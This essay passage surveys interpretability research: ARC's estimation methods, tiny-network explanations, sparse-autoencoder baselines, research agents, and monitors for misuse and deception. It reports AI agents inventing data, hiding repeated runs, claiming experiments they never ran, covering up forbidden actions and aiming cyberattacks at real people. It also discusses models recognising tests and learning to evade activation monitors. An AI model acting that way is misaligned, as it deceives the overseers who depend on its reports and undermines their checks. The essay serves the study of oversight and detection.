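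The "explanation" could pass simply by containing the answer. To prevent this, ARC gives the network a second input, a randomly chosen context, and requires good estimates on average across contexts. A short explanation can't contain the answer for every context, so it has to describe structure that helps with all of them.

Researchers hope that understanding a network will work much better than sampling for rare events, where the advantage matters most. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so an investigator would need about 10¹⁸ samples to see the catastrophe once. Someone who knows that the failures are independent can estimate each probability separately with about a million samples and multiply the results. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes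 an eventual plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train it until the estimate is acceptably small.

So far the clearest success is on untrained MLPs, whose weights are random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that tracks the distribution of each layer's activations instead of running particular inputs. For example, if a neuron's input follows a standard normal distribution and the neuron outputs max(0, input), its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from ten thousand samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

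In a real layer, the neurons' values are correlated and don't follow a perfect bell curve. The method therefore passes summary statistics called cumulants from layer to layer. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher orders describe departures from the bell curve. Tracking higher orders takes more computation but gives a better estimate. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling across a range of amounts of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events.

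The method is weakest on deep networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its squared error grows no faster than (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width and K is the highest order of cumulant. With K = 2, going from four layers to 32 at the same width would multiply that limit by 64. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a public contest to improve on the method. The contest offers at least $100,000 in prizes, according to ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. It also uses random networks, and AIcrowd calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

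An explanation may score well on this measure without any person understanding it. ARC expects the explanation of a large network to be written in a formal language for an algorithm to use, and it may be as long and as unreadable as the network itself. Such an explanation could still make a model safer, but it would not give a person an account like the one Wang and colleagues gave of GPT-2 small.

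### Networks with a few hundred parameters

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks meant as test cases for attempts to explain a network completely. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The ones ARC has studied most read a list of numbers one at a time and are trained to output the position of the second largest.

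| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | Has ARC explained it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

The smallest network has two hidden neurons. ARC's analysis led to an idealised version that never makes a mistake and is simple enough to run by hand. After the first number x₀, the neurons hold max(0, x₀) and max(0, −x₀). Call these p and q. After the second number x₁, they hold

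p′ = max(0, q − p + x₁) and q′ = max(0, p − q − x₁)

Since p − q is x₀, we have p′ = max(0, x₁ − x₀) and q′ = max(0, x₀ − x₁). The network picks the first position if p′ is larger and the second if q′ is. On the list 3, 5, p′ is 2 and q′ is 0, so it correctly picks the first position.

The trained network does nearly the same thing, but in some regions its output depends on a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2¹¹. So it makes mistakes when x₀ and x₁ are almost equal. ARC used the geometry of those regions to calculate an error rate of about 1 in (2π × 2¹¹), or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate as accurately by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

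ARC also has a stricter test of whether an explanation is complete, called surprise accounting. It adds up, in bits, every fact about the weights that the explanation has to check and could not have expected. A check with two equally likely outcomes costs one bit, and finding that two numbers agree to one part in 2¹¹ costs 11. For the 10-parameter network the bill was

14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights + 4 for comparing coefficients + 22 for two near-equalities = 40 bits

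ARC considers an explanation complete if this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. The test penalises explanations that only list cases, because in a deeper network the list would soon contain more bits than the weights do. But nobody can measure exactly how much selection training applied, so applying the test takes some judgement. ARC says only that 40 bits of selection is plausibly about right.

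With 32 parameters, checking every region was already too cumbersome. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons, and ARC found approximate roles for five. One tracks the largest number so far, ignoring the latest. Others help to compute what the maximum would be if one number were left out. These maxima are useful for the task because the lowest of them is the second-largest number. In the list 4, 9, 7, leaving out each number in turn gives maxima of 9, 7 and 9, and the lowest, 7, is the second-largest number in the list. ARC also built a 22-neuron network by hand that uses this idea and is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections that don't fit the pattern, and the errors in the approximations add up. ARC could not use what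 it knew to produce a competitive estimate of the network's accuracy.

This would count as decent progress by the looser standards of a circuit analysis, because five neurons have roles and those roles suggest an algorithm that works. Requiring a numerical measure of progress shows how much is still missing.

Volunteers have since described more of the network's neurons and broken much of its behaviour into linear steps, but their notes do not include the estimate that ARC asked for. AI systems do not seem to have produced one in any published work either. The problem looks well suited to AI agents, because a program can score any proposed method by adding noise to the weights, measuring the accuracy of each altered network, and comparing that with the method's estimate. If agents solve it, the solution will be better evidence of understanding than a high score on a replication test, because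 there is no published answer for them to remember.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano describes the larger programme as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a network's behaviour has an explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, and he gives this less than even odds. He puts the chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. For now, he writes, nobody can predict how often GPT-5.6 will solve a simple type of maths problem without running it.

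### Does it beat something simpler?

Developers who want to know whether a model is safe may not care what share of it anyone can explain. They can judge a tool by its results on a practical task:

gain = score with the tool − score with the best simple method at similar cost

Evaluations can overstate a tool's value if they omit comparisons with other methods. In *AuditBench*, a tool that raised the success rate from 35.5% to 50% would still do worse than text completion, which reached 58%.

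In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published an influential comparison of this kind, *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including types not in the training data. A linear probe on the model's raw activations did almost perfectly. Classifiers that used a small number of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did worse, particularly on the unfamiliar messages, where the team had hoped that meaningful features would help. The team then made SAE research a lower priority.

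This is good evidence against using SAEs to detect something researchers can already name and label. It is weaker evidence against using them to find faults nobody has thought of, because a probe needs labelled examples. Team 1 in Anthropic's auditing game had no such examples when it used an SAE feature to find the invented documents, although semantic search could have found those documents too.

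In December 2025, Neel Nanda and others on the DeepMind team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had been disappointed by progress towards complete reverse-engineering and no longer aimed for it. They recommended starting from a problem that matters for safety, choosing a measurable proxy task, and trying the simplest method first, even if it doesn't use the model's internals.

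This approach gives quick feedback, but the feedback is reliable only if the proxy resembles the real problem. Karvonen and colleagues tested tools that had helped in auditing games and found that they did not help to predict ordinary behaviour. A team that had measured progress only by auditing games would have overestimated the tools.

Leo Gao of OpenAI argued the opposite the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao wrote that people who understand a mechanism can work out why it fails and what else might go wrong, while a method chosen because it works on today's models may stop working on later ones. Gao also argued that ambitious work does have ways to track progress. For instance, in networks trained to have few non-zero weights, researchers can measure the size of the smallest circuit that achieves a given loss on a task.

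Goodfire has split the weight matrices of an ordinary 67-million-parameter language model into simpler pieces and used them to change the model's behaviour without further training. Such edits are a useful check on the decomposition because they can fail. ARC criticises ambitious interpretability research for putting too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. Large language models can easily find the second-largest number in a list, so anyone who hopes to explain such a model completely should first be able to explain a 432-parameter network that does only that.

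The two positions disagree mainly about which failures to expect, and less about the evidence. Few people in the debate claim to know whether the dangerous faults of future models will resemble ones that researchers can plant or label now. If they do, beating simple baselines on those known faults is the right goal. If they don't, gains on today's tasks could be a poor guide to progress, and a deeper account of how networks compute would be worth more than its current usefulness suggests.

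In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The natural measure of progress toward this goal is a detection rate, rather than the percentage of neurons explained or the length of a proof, because Anthropic could meet the goal with most of a model still unexplained. Nobody has a complete list of a real model's problems from which to calculate that rate, so the nearest substitute is the share of deliberately planted faults that are detected.

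## How far can the tools be trusted?

How much trust a tool deserves depends on whether people use it to suggest hypotheses, diagnose a known fault, monitor a deployed model, or certify that a model has no dangerous fault. A tool that finds 90% of planted faults would be a great help to a researcher looking for ideas, but a weak basis for declaring a model safe.

### Suggesting hypotheses

A wrong suggestion wastes the time spent checking it. If a check takes an hour and one suggestion in five is right, finding each correct idea takes about five hours. The 38% failure rate that Parkhamchuk and Payne found among Delphi's descriptions is tolerable when checking takes so little time. Missed ideas are the bigger worry, since users don't see what the tool failed to suggest. Using a tool to suggest ideas requires little evidence beyond a record of useful leads, as long as someone tests each idea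 on data other than the data that prompted it.

*You and Your Research Agent* (2025), for example, describes how Goodfire's staff gave their research agent, Scribe, a sparse autoencoder for the genomics model Evo 2 and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting features. One feature Scribe reported was active on DNA that codes for ribosomal RNA. Researchers at Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already described the same feature in their paper on Evo 2. Goodfire does not discuss whether the language model behind Scribe had been exposed to that paper. This hardly matters if Scribe's finding is treated as a suggestion, because anyone can check the feature against the genome.

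Agents also know something about nearly every field. When Evo 2 behaves differently at TAA, TAG and TGA, an agent recognises these as the three "stop" signals of the genetic code, while a machine-learning specialist might not.

### Agents as researchers

Errors are harder to catch when the agent also tests its own ideas and writes up the results. A programming agent can check its code with a test suite, but research has no equivalent, and Goodfire found that its agents leaned towards optimism. An agent that could not download a dataset might invent data showing the expected trend. Others called an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal", or built a write-up around the one input in 100 that gave a positive result. They also mistook bugs for breakthroughs, accepting 100% accuracy without suspicion.

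Goodfire expected many of these habits to fade as models improved, but several were still present in 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique. Both struggled, then repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

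Reporting only the best of many runs can greatly exaggerate a method's benefit. If identical runs differ by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 will typically score about 1.9 points above the average, even if the method does nothing. An interpretability agent that tries 20 interventions and reports only the largest effect can overstate its findings in the same way.

Other mistakes look more like carelessness. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The equivalent in circuit research would be an agent reporting proof that an attention head does nothing when a bug in the patching code caused the result.

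In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong found that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. In research tasks the models relied on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. This evidence is indirect because the tasks did not involve interpretability, but relying on first attempts is consistent with how Claude Code explained many circuits without running any causal tests.

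One of Goodfire's remedies is to have a second "critic" agent review the first, but a critic built on the same model may be too lenient because models tend to prefer their own work. In Goodfire's own example, GPT-5 spotted an error in code by Claude Sonnet 4, a different developer's model. Goodfire also runs several agents on one question and counts agreement between them as replication. This is reasonable if the agents err independently, but copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

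People can't rely on an agent's written summary to check its work. Tan describes agents that claimed to have run ablation studies when their code showed they hadn't, and adds that nobody yet has tools for evaluating the agents that do the evaluating. A person therefore still has to read the code and raw results, which Goodfire calls the main bottleneck. The company is somewhat reassured that unreviewed experiments don't stop anyone from doing other work, but an unreviewed experiment becomes a risk once someone builds on it.

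Human researchers are prone to the same problems. Nanda said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that it is "really, really easy to fool yourself when doing research". The main difference is that an agent can produce doubtful findings much faster than anyone can review them.

### Diagnosing a known fault

Investigators sometimes start with a fault in a model and look for its cause. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the need for this work is growing at Anthropic, because Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyberattacks at real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. Naming the wrong cause is a serious error here, because it can lead to a repair that hides the fault instead of removing it.

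In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes testing an explanation by whether it lets an expert spot the model's mistake and whether a correction based on it works. In one invented case, a model attributes a patient's tiredness to iron deficiency because that is common at the patient's age. The doctor knows that iron deficiency presents differently in a group this patient belongs to, and can reject the reasoning without knowing anything about neural networks. An explanation that only made the doctor more confident in a wrong answer would fail.

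Another of Barez's examples shows a danger in the second test. A patient with a cough and shortness of breath has just taken a long flight, and the model diagnoses a lung infection. The proposed system reports that the model gave too little weight to jet lag, and offers to adjust the model's features accordingly. But breathlessness after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in the lung, which is an emergency. The correction would have its intended effect, since the model would mention jet lag more often, but it would make the model more dangerous.

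A successful repair is good evidence for a diagnosis only if someone also tests the repair on new cases and checks for side effects. The evidence is stronger if the diagnosis predicts something that rival explanations do not. Anthropic's account of why Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian made such a prediction: it implied that there were faulty training examples, which the researchers then found. One such confirmation can be enough for a diagnosis, because researchers can test the diagnosis against the fault itself.

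### Who explains the explainer?

Most current tools use a language model to write the explanation, so that model's weaknesses affect the explanation. The explainer in a natural language autoencoder starts as a copy of the model under study, which gives it the advantage of having the same internal concepts.

A copy of a model that is used to read the model's activations also starts with the same gaps as the model. Suppose the model has learned from bad examples that an unsafe way of storing passwords is normal. The copy may describe the activations as "routine login code", and the auditor will see nothing odd. That description might even be a fair account of what the model represents, but it doesn't tell the auditor that the passwords are stored unsafely.

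An explainer from another developer may have different gaps, though models trained on similar text will share some. Changing the explainer can also change the results, so a developer who upgrades it has to measure the tool's error rates again. Natural language autoencoders also invent details that are not in the text. An explainer model could also misreport deliberately if it had goals that an accurate report would hinder.

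The best protection against all of these is to confirm important claims by a method that doesn't use the explainer, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did for their case studies. This is practical for a handful of findings in an investigation, but much less practical for a monitor that reads millions of conversations.

### Monitoring a deployed model

In monitoring, false alarms matter almost as much as missed faults, because somebody has to review each alarm. Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when nearly every conversation is harmless.

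Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, give real rates for a monitor at Anthropic. After each response, the system asks Claude whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request. It doesn't read activations, so it is not an interpretability tool, but the arithmetic is the same for one. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful. The share of alarms that are real is

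share real = s × p / [s × p + f × (1 − p)]

where s is the share of harmful conversations that the monitor flags, f is the share of harmless ones that it flags, and p is the share of all conversations that are harmful. The table applies s = 0.78 and f = 0.01 to a million conversations, with invented values of p.

| Harmful conversations | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
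|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7,800 | 9,900 | 44% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 780 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 78 | 9,999 | 0.8% |

In the last row, reviewers would read about 129 alarms for each real one. Catching every harmful conversation would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 0.8% to 1%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 13,000. Confirming a rate that low is also hard, because it takes around 400,000 harmless conversations to see 30 false alarms.

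A monitor whose alarms are mostly false can still be useful. This one reduced a million conversations to about 10,000, which a slower, more careful check can then sort. It also flagged 94% of the conversations that Claude's assessment scored as high priority for human review. But a developer can't treat a single alarm as proof, for instance by closing an account without looking further. This caution matters even more for a monitor that looks for deception by the model itself, which may be much rarer than misuse by users. Nobody knows p for deception, and there are few real examples from which to measure s.

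The obvious alternative for detecting deception is to read what the model writes, including its reasoning. Lindsey expects this to catch less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

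Anthropic has responded by building monitors that inspect activations. In the update, dated December 3, 2026, Lindsey writes that the company now runs monitors in production that are based on tools for translating activations into text. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This assessment is credible because it comes from the people who developed the tools and have the most reason to promote them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published a day earlier, is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. It describes many of the techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood, and warns that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

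### Certifying that a model is safe

In the other uses, people can judge a tool by what it finds, but a certificate depends on the tool finding no faults. That result is informative only if the tool would probably have found a fault if there were one.

Suppose developers put the chance that a new model has a dangerous fault at 10%. They run an audit that never raises a false alarm and has a probability d of finding such a fault. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining chance of a fault is

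0.1 × (1 − d) / [0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9]

With the best tool in *AuditBench*, the agent found the hidden behaviour 58% of the time. If a model has a 10% chance of having a fault, a clean audit at that detection rate lowers the chance to only 4.5%. A detection rate of 90% would lower it to 1.1%, and reaching 0.1% would take a rate of about 99.1%. To demonstrate that last rate with 95% confidence, an agent would have to find about 330 different planted faults without missing any, and *AuditBench* has 14 kinds. The planted faults would also have to be as hard to find as a real one, and nobody knows how hard that is.

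Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, doubts that the field can reach such a level for a superintelligent model. The essay responds to an argument Nanda used to accept, that developers can only be sure about a model by looking inside it. A deceptive model can say whatever its developers want to hear, but faking its internal computations should be much harder. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei had expressed a related hope that developers who could see inside a model might be able to block every jailbreak systematically instead of finding each one by trial.

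Nanda replies that this argument holds interpretability to a lower standard than tests of behaviour. Interpretability tools make errors even when no model is trying to fool them, and superposition makes it hard to know what they have missed. Researchers can find evidence for a deceptive mechanism, but to show that a model has none, they would need to know how much of the model they must understand. Nanda asks whether that is 90%, 99% or 99.99%.

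One reader suggested getting round this by understanding 99.9% of a model and running only that part, which would leave out any mechanism that might be hidden in the rest. Nanda answered that researchers use "understand" too loosely for this to work. For example, the exact sizes of the activations in an SAE's reconstruction may carry information that is missing from every description of its features, so the hidden mechanism could survive in the part that counts as understood. The proposal is also far from practical, since ARC has not managed to fully explain a network with 432 parameters.

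Nanda is less sure about the future than the essay's title suggests. His forecast covers only research by people, and he declines to predict what a very large number of AIs doing research might achieve. That exception looks more important now than it did in 2025, because in one year agents went from repairing almost none of the damaged networks in one benchmark to repairing most of them.

Developers have to judge the safety of their models anyway, and they do it by combining arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" (serious bad aims that affect a model's behaviour generally and that nobody has noticed) is very unlikely. The report supports this with four weaker claims, each of which makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". These claims draw on experience with earlier models, training processes that were adversarial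 by design, the training these particular models received, and the results of an alignment assessment.

Weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they would fail for different reasons. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If they do, the alignment assessment would be less reliable, and the experience with earlier models probably would be too, since those models could also have recognised their tests.

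### One layer among several

Nanda concludes that developers should keep interpretability as one part of a portfolio of methods, where it is valuable because it makes different mistakes from the others. Suppose one monitor reads a model's outputs, another reads its activations, and each misses 20% of faults. Only 4% of faults escape both monitors if their misses are independent, but 20% still escape if both miss exactly the same faults.

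Developers can also reduce false alarms by combining two monitors. If 100 of a million conversations are harmful, a monitor that catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces 80 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If reviewers look only at conversations that two such monitors both flag, and the monitors' errors are independent, they see about 64 real alarms and 100 false ones. The share of real alarms rises from under 1% to 39%, but 36 of the 100 harmful conversations are missed instead of 20.

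We don't yet know how independent the errors are in practice. A comment on Nanda's essay suggests that a released model's activations may reveal more than its words, because companies train their models hard to sound friendly and honest. That advantage could disappear if a developer also trained the model until the activation monitor stopped raising alarms, because the model might learn to evade the monitor instead of stopping the bad behaviour. Explainers that start as copies of the target model, and monitors that ask a model to assess itself, are also likely to miss some of the same things as the model they examine.

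Each layer should therefore be measured by how much it catches that the others miss. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, which is a good reason to keep it even at a detection rate of 78%. Interpretability monitors need the same comparison, and a simple one can pass. Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

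Some safety layers do not rely on detection. Another commenter on Nanda's essay pointed out that research on AI control, which looks for ways to use models safely even if they are untrustworthy, usually assumes that every method of reading a model's intentions has failed. It relies mainly on limiting what the model can do. For example, a model with no access to a company's payment system can't empty the company's accounts, even if nobody understands how the model works internally.
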